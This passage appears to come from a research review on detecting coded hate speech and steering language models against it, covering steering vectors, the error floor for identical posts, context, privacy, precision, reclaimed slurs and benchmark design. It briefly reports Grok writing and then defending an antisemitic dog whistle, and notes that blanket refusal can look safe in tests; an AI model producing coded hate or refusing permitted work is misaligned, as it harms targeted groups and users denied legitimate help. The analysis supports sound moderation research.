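Coded hate probably differs from harmless text in inconsistent ways, which would make steering unreliable. Wei and colleagues describe six types of implicit hate, including abbreviations and irony. An abbreviation differs from its harmless counterpart in what a word refers to, while an ironic remark differs in whether the speaker means it.

If k types each have their own direction, all at right angles to one another, and an engineer averages these directions into one, the average has a cosine of 1/√k with each. Projecting it out removes only 1/k of the hostile component from a text of any one type. With three types, the cosine is 0.58 and projection removes a third of the component; with six, the cosine is 0.41 and projection removes a sixth. In the six-type case, projection also pushes the text's activations backwards along the five directions they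 didn't contain.

This is close to a worst case. The six types probably have something in common, since they all convey hostility towards a group, and a direction for that shared hostility would work better. But an engineer would have to find that direction among much larger differences in vocabulary, tone and topic.

Engineers could also project out several directions at once, as the toxic subspace method does, but every extra direction removes something else the model may use. On Qwen3 14B, Duan and colleagues found that removing a larger subspace lowered toxicity further but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A set of directions built from known codes might also miss a new kind of code.

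Narrower categories may be easier to steer. In *Dialz*, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025) built separate steering vectors for stereotypes about race, gender and religion from 500, 242 and 78 sentence pairs, respectively. They applied each vector to Mistral 7B on 50 prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10. For comparison, they tried adding an instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes.

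| Stereotypes about | No control | Instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gender | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Religion | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

This is the best evidence here that steering can reduce harm that doesn't depend on slurs. Steering had a large effect for race but barely beat the instruction for gender. The researchers didn't test one vector for all three categories, so the results don't show that using a separate vector for each helped. Refusals would also get low stereotype ratings, so they may account for part of the improvement.

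### Suppressing a meaning or strengthening it

Researchers usually use steering to weaken a harmful concept. For coded harm this can backfire, because a model that no longer represents the hostile meaning of a phrase may keep using the phrase as if it were innocent. Sun and colleagues instead reduced implicit bias by inserting activations that represented race.

An example from Siddique and colleagues shows what a stronger representation might do. Asked for a story about a stereotypical Black man, Mistral began one about an intimidating man from inner-city Chicago. With the steering vector for racial stereotypes, it objected to the request and explained why stereotypes are harmful. The steered model could still represent stereotypes, since it wrote about them. But the prompt contained the word "stereotypical", so the model didn't have to detect anything hidden. A request that only mentioned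 the inner city would be a harder test.

Strengthening recognition also has risks. A model steered to notice antisemitism might treat every use of "cosmopolitan" as an attack on Jews and flag travel writing. If the steering strengthened hostility rather than recognition of it, the model might write more hate.

The better choice depends partly on what the model is used for. A model that screens posts has to recognise the hostile meaning, so suppressing that meaning would make it worse at screening. If a chatbot uses both a probe and steering, the probe should read the activations first, because steering may erase the signal the probe detects, as projection did in the two-activation example.

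Strengthening the coded meaning could improve a chatbot's own writing if the model avoids hate that it recognises. But Grok defended "every damn time" after explaining it, so better recognition alone would probably not have stopped it. Engineers could test a model in advance by replacing a dog whistle in a prompt with the plain name of its target. If the model then declines to continue, it probably needs help recognising the code. If it continues, they need to make it less likely to write hate that it recognises.

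## When the text alone cannot decide

"The cosmopolitan elite has ruined this city" may or may not be an attack on Jews, depending on who posts it. If a moderation system receives only that sentence, no probe can distinguish a hostile post from an innocent one.

### The error floor

A language model with fixed weights computes its activations from its input. Identical posts therefore produce identical activations, and a probe gives them all the same score. Let p be the share of these posts that are harmful. A control that flags them all is wrong about the harmless share, 1 − p, and a control that passes them all is wrong about p. A control that flags a random fraction q of them has an error rate of

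q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

This always lies between p and 1 − p, so the error rate on these posts is at least min(p, 1 − p).

Suppose that 20 of 100 identical posts are hostile, so p = 0.2. Passing them all misses 20 hostile posts, flagging them all wrongly flags 80, and tossing a coin for each gets about 50 wrong. The lowest expected error rate is therefore 20%. A larger model that knew every dog whistle could do no better, and neither could a human moderator who saw only the text, because the most either could learn from it is that such posts are hostile one time in five.

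Other information can lower the floor by dividing the posts into groups. In this invented example, the system also sees the thread and the speaker's earlier posts:

| Thread | Speaker's earlier posts | Posts | Hostile | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic | Antisemitic | 15 | 14 | Flag | 1 |
| Antisemitic | Not antisemitic | 10 | 2 | Pass | 2 |
| Ordinary | Antisemitic | 5 | 3 | Flag | 2 |
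| Ordinary | Not antisemitic | 70 | 1 | Pass | 1 |

With the thread alone, the best rule is to flag the 25 posts in antisemitic threads and pass the other 75. That produces 9 + 4 = 13 errors, so the floor drops from 20% to 13%. With the speaker's history as well, it drops to 6%. Knowing the community could also help, since the sentence is more likely to be hostile on Stormfront than on a restaurant forum.

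Informative context doesn't always reduce the minimum number of errors. If half of 100 posts came from threads where 30% of posts were hostile and half from threads where 10% were, the best decision would still be to pass them all, with 15 + 5 = 20 errors.

The calculation treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. A platform that cares more about one might choose a different rule, but it still couldn't separate identical posts. The floor matters most for emoji and stock phrases such as "every damn time", because longer posts are rarely identical and usually contain more clues.

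### How often people need the thread

In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues had people label comments from Wikipedia discussions with and without the previous comment and the discussion title. In one experiment, context reversed 5% of the labels. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that this experiment covered 250 comments and that most of the reversals were from non-toxic to toxic.

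Context can also show that a post is not abusive. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Menini and colleagues in which annotators relabelled tweets after seeing the conversation. The share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%.

If context changes the right label for only 5% of comments, a classifier that already judges every comment correctly on its own text can gain at most 5 percentage points of accuracy by using context. Such comments are also rare, so a classifier has few examples to learn from. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) therefore introduced a dataset of 10,000 posts that people had rated both with and without context. It also proposed training systems to predict which posts need context, so that moderators would read the parent post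 only when it was likely to matter.

Dog whistles probably need context more often than ordinary Wikipedia comments do, but none of these studies measured that.

### Whether classifiers use it

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the context and found no evidence that any of them helped. Much more recently, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) came close to the same result in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*. They collected 7,388 English and Danish replies with their parent comments, then trained four small language models to judge whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with its parent comment.

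Adding the parent comment raised the best model's average F1 from 81.6% to 82.0%, but another model's fell by 2 points. On the hateful replies alone, only one of the four models improved, and another's F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.37.

Results on the agreement task suggest that the models used the parent comment poorly. Whether a reply agrees with a comment depends on what the comment says, yet the best model's F1 rose only from 0.71 to 0.72 when the model was given the comment. Either most replies show on their own whether they agree, or the models failed to relate the two texts. The null result for hate is therefore weak evidence that threads contain no useful information.

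Other experiments found gains from adding context. Brook and Markov report that earlier researchers improved F1 by 2 to 6 points by adding usernames, article titles or previous comments. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) also found substantial improvements from adding the parent tweet's content, but none from adding account information. However, the account information described the person who received the reply, not the person who wrote it, and the labels came from Perspective API, which scores text. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the speaker's identity is irrelevant.

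Brook and Markov tested another kind of context by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write neutral background information about each tweet in Latent Hatred, without telling it that the purpose was to detect hate. A small model turned the tweet and the background into separate embeddings, and a classifier used both. This raised macro F1 from 0.72 without background to 0.75. Joining the two texts before embedding them gave 0.73, and having Gemini rewrite the tweet to include the background gave 0.71, slightly worse than using no background.

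The best version also got some tweets wrong that the classifier without background had gotten right, missing 158 hateful ones and wrongly flagging 187 harmless ones. One of the harmless tweets warned people against becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement. The background explained the movement's ideology, and the classifier then treated the warning as hateful.

Gemini wrote the background from the tweet alone, so two identical tweets would get much the same background whoever had posted them. This method therefore can't lower the error floor, but it can supply knowledge that a small classifier lacks, such as the meaning of "groyper".

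### The privacy cost of knowing the speaker

In the invented example, adding the speaker's history removed more than half of the errors the system still made after it had the thread. To use that history, a platform has to link each post to the account's past and keep a judgement about the person. The system would flag all five people with antisemitic histories who posted in ordinary threads, although two of them meant nothing hostile this time.

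Even detectors that read only text pick up information about who wrote it. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, trained BERT to detect hate speech, then fitted a probe to predict the author from its activations. On tweets by ten authors, the probe identified the correct author 88% of the time, compared with 84% for a probe on BERT before the hate speech training and 53% for always guessing the most frequent author.

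Three accounts wrote 97% of those tweets, so the task was easier than it sounds. On Reddit posts by 25 authors, the probe was right 40% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and the hate speech training didn't improve its accuracy. The activations of ordinary language models evidently already contain clues to authorship, so a company that stores them for later screening may be storing more about its users than it intends.

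The detectors' false-positive rate on the tweets also varied widely between authors, averaging 16% across them with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Small numbers of tweets per author may explain some of that spread. The rest would mean that the detectors wrongly flag certain people because of how they write.

Group membership is even harder to account for, because a platform would need to know or guess its users' race, religion or sexuality to decide whether a slur comes from a member of the group it targets. The thread is a better place to start, since it is already attached to the post and requires no personal data about the speaker.

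### When most uses are innocent

A control can do well on a test set and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because coded uses of a common word are rare. If a share π of posts are coded, the control catches a share r of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 2% of one million posts containing a term such as "cosmopolitan" use it as code, and the control catches 80% of those, it catches 16,000 coded posts.

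| False-positive rate | Harmless posts flagged | All posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 294,000 | 310,000 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 25,800 | 62% |

At the higher rate, the control flags 18 harmless posts for every coded one. It would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6% for even half its flags to be correct.

A false-positive rate of 30% is realistic for implicit hate detection. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tested Qwen2.5 7B on Latent Hatred. Without worked examples in its prompt, the model wrongly flagged 34% of harmless tweets. With eight examples, chosen for their similarity to the tweet or for concerning the same group, it wrongly flagged 23% of harmless tweets and caught 78% of hateful ones, and 68% of its flags were correct.

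That precision depends on a dataset in which more than a third of the tweets are hateful. If the same error rates held for a term that is coded 2% of the time, precision would be about 7%.

Precision also depends on the community. On a forum where 20% of uses are coded, a control with an 80% catch rate and a 30% false-positive rate would have a precision of 40% instead of 5%. The precision is higher only because a smaller share of the uses are harmless.

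### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms affect some users more than others. Members of groups that face abuse often repeat hostile words to reclaim, discuss or condemn them.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited how models handle reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They used 300 posts, 100 each for the N-word, a homophobic slur and a misogynistic slur. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority judged the slur reclaimed in about 59% of posts. The audit covered four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, which is being retired.

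The systems' agreement with the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance, and nearly every system scored below 0 for the N-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of the systems that allowed it. Several improved, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most, with its F1 on reclaimed uses rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores for derogatory posts also fell, so the gain came mainly from being more lenient overall, which would let more real abuse through.

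Part of the disagreement reflects missing information. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the original prompt didn't tell the models this. A model given only the post had to infer who wrote it, and a cautious judgment might have been right if the author was an outsider. Better definitions can't supply the author's identity. But the systems still made many mistakes when the new prompt included the assumption, so missing information wasn't the only problem.

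Dialect creates a similar problem. Chance and Chang cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. People who answer hate also risk being wrongly flagged, like the Twitter user who warned a racist that people now knew what "googles" and "skypes" meant. Probes that react to alarming words in harmless prompts may well react to such replies too.

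Some people write in code to protect themselves. A gay teenager might use a term that relatives won't recognise, and a government's critic might replace a leader's name because censors delete posts that contain it. Like dog whistles, these messages hide their meaning from some readers, but they have no victim. A control that detected hidden meanings in general would expose these messages along with coded hate.

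Brook and Markov warn that anyone can adapt a hate speech detector to suppress other content by retraining it with different labels. This is especially easy with a linear probe, which takes little data and computation to fit. The underlying model may also have political leanings. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that widely used models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech. This finding is about text that models write, and whether they would also misjudge coded dissent has not been tested.

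### Broad detection or restraint

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2026 it ruled on two posts that used monkey emoji to refer to Black people. The Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) sets out much of the case for detecting coded hate more broadly.

The first post, from Brazil, showed a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Captions named the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising in Brazilian football. The second was a comment on a video posted by someone in Ireland who had witnessed racist abuse in the street. The commenter looked forward to "some glorious fun" with all the monkeys, using emoji in place of the word "monkeys".

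Meta's classifier labeled the first post harmless and couldn't establish that the second was in English. Human reviewers left both up on appeal, and Meta removed them only after the Board took up the cases. Both mistakes were avoidable, because the captions and the Irish video made the meaning clear. The Board told Meta to audit its training data and keep adding new hateful uses of emoji.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, makes a similar argument. Its examples include an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with text reading "- 6 million" followed by a juice-box emoji. If a platform acts only on explicit words, the people targeted by such posts have to find and report them.

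The same emoji illustrates the case for restraint. The Oversight Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on each of Meta's two platforms. Most were animal videos, memes and pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users dehumanised them, others condemned racism, and some who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves, though the Board couldn't verify who they were. Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to limit wrongful removals.

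The Oversight Board (2024) warned that automation amplifies human error and leaves little time for oversight. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), by the European civil society law organisation ECNL, says that human moderators are vital for understanding context, but that their work is expensive and often psychologically harmful.

Language models might ease the conflict because they can read a whole thread. When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely on them more, the Oversight Board's co-chairs hoped for fewer wrongful removals. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In October, the Oversight Board repeated the concern in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) and asked the public how companies should test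 such systems and when they should pass posts to human reviewers.

The mistakes a language model can correct depend on when it reviews a post. In the monkey emoji cases, Meta said that its language models gave a second opinion mainly on posts already flagged for removal. Used this way, they can keep harmless posts from being removed, but they can't catch coded hate that the first classifier missed.

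A broad first check followed by a careful second one could do both. Suppose the probe with the 30% false-positive rate only selects posts for a second check, which reads the thread, keeps 90% of the coded posts and clears 95% of the harmless ones. Of the 310,000 selected posts, 14,400 coded and 14,700 harmless ones would remain, so precision would rise from 5% to almost 50%. But nearly a third of all the posts would need a second check, and about half of the final flags would still be wrong, which is too many for automatic removal.

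Chance and Chang recommend human review wherever the meaning depends on who is speaking. The Oversight Board considered removal necessary for the two monkey posts, but it encourages milder measures for more ambiguous ones, such as asking users to reconsider a post. Both proposals allow for a control that may detect more than it should act on. Both also need reviewers who can see the thread and know the language. The reviewer first assigned to the Brazilian post did not know the language.

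The free-expression argument is weaker when the control screens a chatbot's own answers. If xAI had stopped Grok from writing "every damn time" after a Jewish surname, a false alarm would have blocked a machine's harmless joke rather than a user's post. xAI could therefore accept a much higher false-positive rate for Grok's answers than a platform could for its users' posts. It would still need to let Grok explain a dog whistle to someone who has just encountered one.

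## How to test a control on coded and changing language

Benchmark scores usually come from a random split, in which researchers shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. If 50 posts use "Skype" as a slur and the test set is a tenth of the data, about 45 of those posts go into training and five into the test set. A classifier can catch those five because the same slur appeared in training. The score then measures how well it detects familiar terms, but a platform also needs it to detect new ones.

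How the data is split into training and test sets can change a score substantially. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) trained BERT and three similar models to detect hate speech. They then clustered the posts by the models' final-layer activations and moved whole clusters into the test set, keeping the share of hateful posts the same in both sets. On a Reddit dataset, random splits gave an F1 of about 82% on hateful posts. When the test set came from the clusters farthest from the rest, F1 mostly fell to between 0% and 25%. On a second dataset, classifiers trained on such splits still did about as well as ordinary ones on randomly chosen posts, so the training had worked.

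This is close to a worst case, because Züfle and colleagues looked for difficult splits and used small models. But they found no single visible property of the posts that explained which splits were hard, so holding out particular words is a useful test that won't reveal everything a control misses.

### Do fixed benchmarks predict results on newer language?

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on fixed benchmarks and on two tests of changing language. The models included GPT-4o, Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and several sizes of open models, but no probes. The researchers asked the general-purpose models to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic" without giving them examples.

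The first test used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset. GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 of 0.71 averaged over the six yearly scores. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the period, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" meaning ham, and miss newer ones, such as "gammon" as a political insult.

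The published scores point to a simpler explanation for much of this drop. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost nothing. A classifier that passes every post has an F1 on harmless posts of

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of posts that are harmless. The service's scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that this share rose from about 50% to about 70%. A classifier's precision falls when hateful posts become rarer, and so does its F1 on them, even if its error rates stay the same.

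Based on a calculation from its scores, GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while its false-positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.64, so the changing mix of hateful and non-hateful posts explains roughly three-quarters of the decline. A test over time should report the catch rate and the false-positive rate for each period, because F1 is affected by changes in both the control and the mix of posts.

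The second test used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaced a word with a term that became current between 2020 and 2023 and kept the meaning the same. Some were new names ("long covid"), some were built from existing words ("doomscrolling"), and some were old words with new senses ("ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles). Since the meaning hadn't changed, the verdict shouldn't change either. The researchers measured how often it did:

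label-flip rate = pairs with different verdicts / all pairs

They also counted how often a model followed the instruction for the original sentence but not for the new one, which they call hallucination. Six of the 20 models flipped their label on more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o flipped on 9.4%. Perspective flipped on 2.9% and had the highest macro F1, 0.71. Hallucination was usually rarer than flips, though one model reached 10.9%. On average, flips were most common for words built from existing ones. Some models never flipped because they gave every sentence the same label, so a low flip rate is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy.

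Finally, the researchers ranked the models on four fixed benchmarks and compared these rankings with those from the new tests. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives the correlations, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Fixed benchmark | Posts by year | New words |
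|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) |
| Latent Hatred | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) |

None of the benchmarks reliably predicted which models would do well on the new tests. Every interval includes zero, so the negative numbers don't show that good benchmark scores go with poor results on newer language. With only 20 models, several of them versions of one another, most of the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest positive relationship.

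Language change may not be the only reason for the weak correlations. The Singaporean posts differ from the benchmarks in place and topic, and few of the new words relate to hate. Even the fixed benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.36 on average. An engineer choosing a control for coded hate would still be unwise to rely on its benchmark ranking.

### Choosing the test posts

Suppose a platform wants to test a probe for coded antisemitism. A good test would have five parts.

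1. **Hold out whole terms.** The testers divide the terms into a training list and a test list before collecting posts, and keep related terms on the same list. This matters because many codes share parts. An expert working with de Kock and colleagues confirmed 1,401 in-group terms from the Incels forum, and 570 of them contained one of seven common word parts, such as "cel", "maxx" or "pill". A probe trained on "gymcel" might catch "tallcel" by its suffix, which would be useful but wouldn't show that it can handle an unrelated code.

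2. **Use later posts.** These should date from after the end of the language model's training data and after the newest post used to train the probe. De Kock's collection of 19.4 million dated forum posts ends in November 2024, so recent models may have read some of it. The testers should report results separately for old terms in new posts and for terms that are themselves new. The harmless posts should come from the same months and forums, or the probe could succeed by recognising the news of the day.

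3. **Pair coded uses with literal ones.** Each test term should appear in both senses, in posts that are otherwise as similar as possible. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the coded use gets the higher score. A keyword list gives both posts the same score, so it can't do better than chance. The 19-word lexicon by Franzese and colleagues is a possible starting point, since it lists 73 neutral and 44 derogatory senses. If the text alone can't settle which sense a writer meant, the probe needs the thread as well.

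4. **Add invented terms.** The testers write a short thread in which the earlier posts make clear that a made-up word stands for Jews, and a second thread in which the same word stands for a football club. Both threads end with the same sentence, so only the context can separate them. The replacement of opioid slang with Pokémon names by Carpenter and colleagues was a simpler version of this test. Some of the invented codes should be ordinary words with a new meaning, which are probably harder to catch than made-up ones.

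5. **Include harmless coded speech.** Slang, private jokes and protective codes also have meanings that outsiders miss. The test needs enough of them to show whether the probe treats unfamiliar language as hostile.

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) offers material for the last part. Its dataset contains 3,405 harmless sentences, taken from film and television subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, that together use more than 500 queer slang terms. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier built to filter training data flagged 7.8% of the sentences as toxic, and a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.2%. The classifiers mistakenly gave high scores to reclaimed slurs and also to drag slang such as "throw shade", which has roots in Black and Latine communities.

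The first classifier made few false accusations partly because it rarely flagged anything, so these numbers alone don't show that it is better. When Veloso and colleagues tested both classifiers on a balanced set of 790 harmful and harmless sentences, the first caught only 29% of the harmful ones, while HateBERT caught 80%. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of testing only on harmful items. Such a test can't separate good judgement from blanket refusal, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026).

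### What to compare the probe with

The probe's score means little without scores from simpler systems on the same test. If a text-only classifier trained on the same posts does as well as the probe, there is no evidence that the activations add anything. Tsatsos found that probes outperformed such a classifier, but by less on a new dataset, so the comparison has to include the held-out terms and later posts. A small language model fine-tuned on the training posts is a harder baseline to beat, because it also encodes some information about what words mean.

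Testers should run a glossary lookup twice, once with only the training terms and once with all the terms. The first run shows how many test posts also contain a familiar code, and the second shows what a platform could achieve with a perfectly current list. The lookup can flag far more literal uses than coded ones. Only 28 of the 5,895 tweets containing "smack" that Carpenter and colleagues examined were about opioids.

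The third comparison is with a language-model judge that reads the same text and thread as the probe. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested judges on a dataset of Chinese coded language. When its prompt described in detail how writers hide meanings, GPT-5.4 classified 84.3% of the texts correctly, while none of the trained text classifiers reached 68.4%. A probe could therefore beat a text-only classifier by ten points and still be well behind a judge.

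The probe might still be useful in that case, since it costs far less to run on every message. The platform could have the probe select posts for the judge and compare the results with those of the judge alone. It should finalize the judge's prompt before seeing the test posts. In the Chinese experiment, GPT-5.4 was 3.8 points more accurate with the researchers' description of coded language than with the best competing description, so repeated adjustments to the prompt could easily give the judge a misleading lead.

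### Finding out why the control missed a post

A control can miss a coded term because the model hasn't learned the coded meaning, has learned it but doesn't represent it, or represents it without triggering the control. A catch rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, but testers can narrow them down by running three checks on every test term.

Testers first ask the model what the term means, once without a hint and once with a hint that it may be a code. They ask the same questions about ordinary words to see how often the hint leads the model to invent a coded meaning. They then train a new probe to separate coded from literal uses of other terms and apply it to this term. Finally, they run the control they are testing on the same posts. The table shows how to interpret the results when the control misses the coded uses.

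| Model explains the term | Fresh probe separates the uses | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model lacks the meaning | Newer training data, or a definition in the prompt |
| Yes | No | The model doesn't represent the meaning in these posts | More context, another layer or a later token |
| Yes | Yes | The control looks for something else, or its threshold is too high | New training pairs or a new threshold |
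| No | Yes | The surrounding words reveal the hostility, but the control ignores them | New training pairs |

The fresh probe is the least certain of the three checks. It may fail because it has too few examples or because the coded sense of the term has its own direction. It may also succeed for the wrong reason, for example because the coded posts are angrier. Retraining it on randomly shuffled labels shows how well it can score by chance. For a few important terms, the testers could also copy activations between the coded and literal versions and see whether the model's interpretation changes.

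These checks can change what an engineer does next. Suppose the control misses 40 coded posts, and the model can't explain the terms in 25 of them. New training examples for the control might help with the other 15 but are unlikely to help with most of the 25.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Testers have to choose the threshold using data other than the test posts. If they try several thresholds on the test posts and report the best result, they are relying on labels that nobody would have beforehand.

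Even a threshold fixed in advance can transfer badly to another dataset. Tsatsos set thresholds on XSTest to catch 90% of toxic prompts, but they caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores.

AUC can hide this problem. Suppose four harmful posts score 5, 6, 7 and 8, four harmless ones score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 4.5. The next month, every score is 3 points lower. All the harmful posts still score above the harmless ones, so the AUC is 1 in both months. But the harmful posts now score 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the control catches only one of them.

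Tsatsos recommends setting the threshold again for each new dataset. This is difficult for new codes, because a platform rarely has labelled examples of a term that appeared last week. But it has plenty of recent posts, nearly all harmless. It could take a sample, remove the hateful posts that reviewers find, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the rest exceed. This would keep the false-positive rate near 1% as scores drift, although the catch rate could still fall. A realistic test would set the threshold on one month's harmless posts and measure both error rates on the next month's posts.

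### How many posts, and how many terms?

Tests of dog whistles are often small, and small tests give uncertain results. If a control catches 20 of 25 coded posts, its catch rate in the test is 80%. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for the true rate, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of posts and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 25, the interval runs from about 61% to 91%. A second control that caught 17 of another 25 posts, or 68%, might easily be as good.

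The formula assumes that each post is independent evidence. Posts that share a term aren't, because a control that misses "Skype" in one post will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of posts:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of posts per term and ρ is the correlation between results for posts with the same term. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and an observed catch rate of 80%.

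| Posts | Terms | Effective number of posts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 25 | 5 | 8 | 46% to 95% |
| 250 | 5 | 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 250 | 50 | 83 | 70% to 87% |

Collecting ten times as many posts for the same five terms barely narrows the interval, while spreading 250 posts over 50 terms narrows it a great deal. Since nobody knows ρ beforehand, testers can instead draw whole terms at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculate the catch rate, and repeat the process a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the catch rate depends on the choice of terms.

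Overlapping training sets cause a similar problem. Any two of Tsatsos's eight rounds of testing on XSTest shared six of their seven training groups, so the results tended to be correlated, which makes the published intervals too narrow. Tsatsos therefore gives more weight to agreement between the four model families, and to the separate test on OR-Bench, than to any single interval.

Testers need a large sample of harmless posts to show that a control has a low false-positive rate. If the control flags none of 300 independent harmless posts, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 1%. If they test only 30 and it flags none, the true rate could still be almost 10%, which is far too high for a word with common harmless uses, such as "cosmopolitan".

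### Judging what a steered model writes

Steering tests have no ready-made labels because the model writes new text each time. A person or an automated tool has to score the outputs, and that scorer can have the same weaknesses as the control. If Perspective API both labelled the training data and grades the steered model, it will probably miss the same kind of coded hate both times, and the steering will look successful.

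Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026) found this loop throughout language-model research. Developers used Perspective's scores to label training data, to choose which texts to remove from it, and then to grade the models. One of the paper's examples is DExperts. The small replication of that method on ToxiGen prompts also relied on Perspective alone for evaluation.

Switching from Perspective to another scorer may not solve the problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on public datasets released by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. Testers therefore need to check where a scorer's labels came from and, for coded hate, try the scorer on matched pairs before relying on it to score a model's output.

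Human readers are the best check if they know the code. In the dog-whistle test by Kruk and colleagues, crowdworkers picked out the dog whistle with only 49% accuracy, even though they could choose from a list. To label extremist slang, de Kock and colleagues instead hired doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in the rhetoric of the two forums.

The readers should see steered and unsteered answers in random order, without knowing which is which. They should rate hostility separately from coherence and mark refusals, because a model that refuses or writes nonsense can score as free of hostility. A third set of answers, from a model steered equally strongly in a random direction, would show how much of any improvement comes simply from disturbing the model. Some prompts should name the target group and others should use a code for it, to test whether steering also lowers hostility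 when the language is coded.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29.

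Some of those results were already hard to repeat, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without giving researchers a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A developer who compared a steered model's new score with one published a year earlier might therefore have measured a change in Perspective rather than an effect of steering.

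Studies that rely on the same scorer also share its biases. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than the same text in other languages. On average, a platform using its scores would have moderated four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. If a steered model wrote in both languages, its German answers could look worse because of this bias alone.

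After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the experiment in which dog whistles lowered its toxicity scores, or extend it to newer terms. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so later tools can be compared with it on those texts. But a test of changing language also needs scores for new text, which the archive can't provide.

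They advise researchers to use human labels where possible, or open models whose exact version others can download and run again. OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, but using it could again leave researchers dependent on a model they don't control, because OpenAI can change the model without changing the name. For coded hate, using at least two scorers with different training data would be safer than using one. Human readers could then focus on the outputs where the scorers disagree.

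### When annotators disagree

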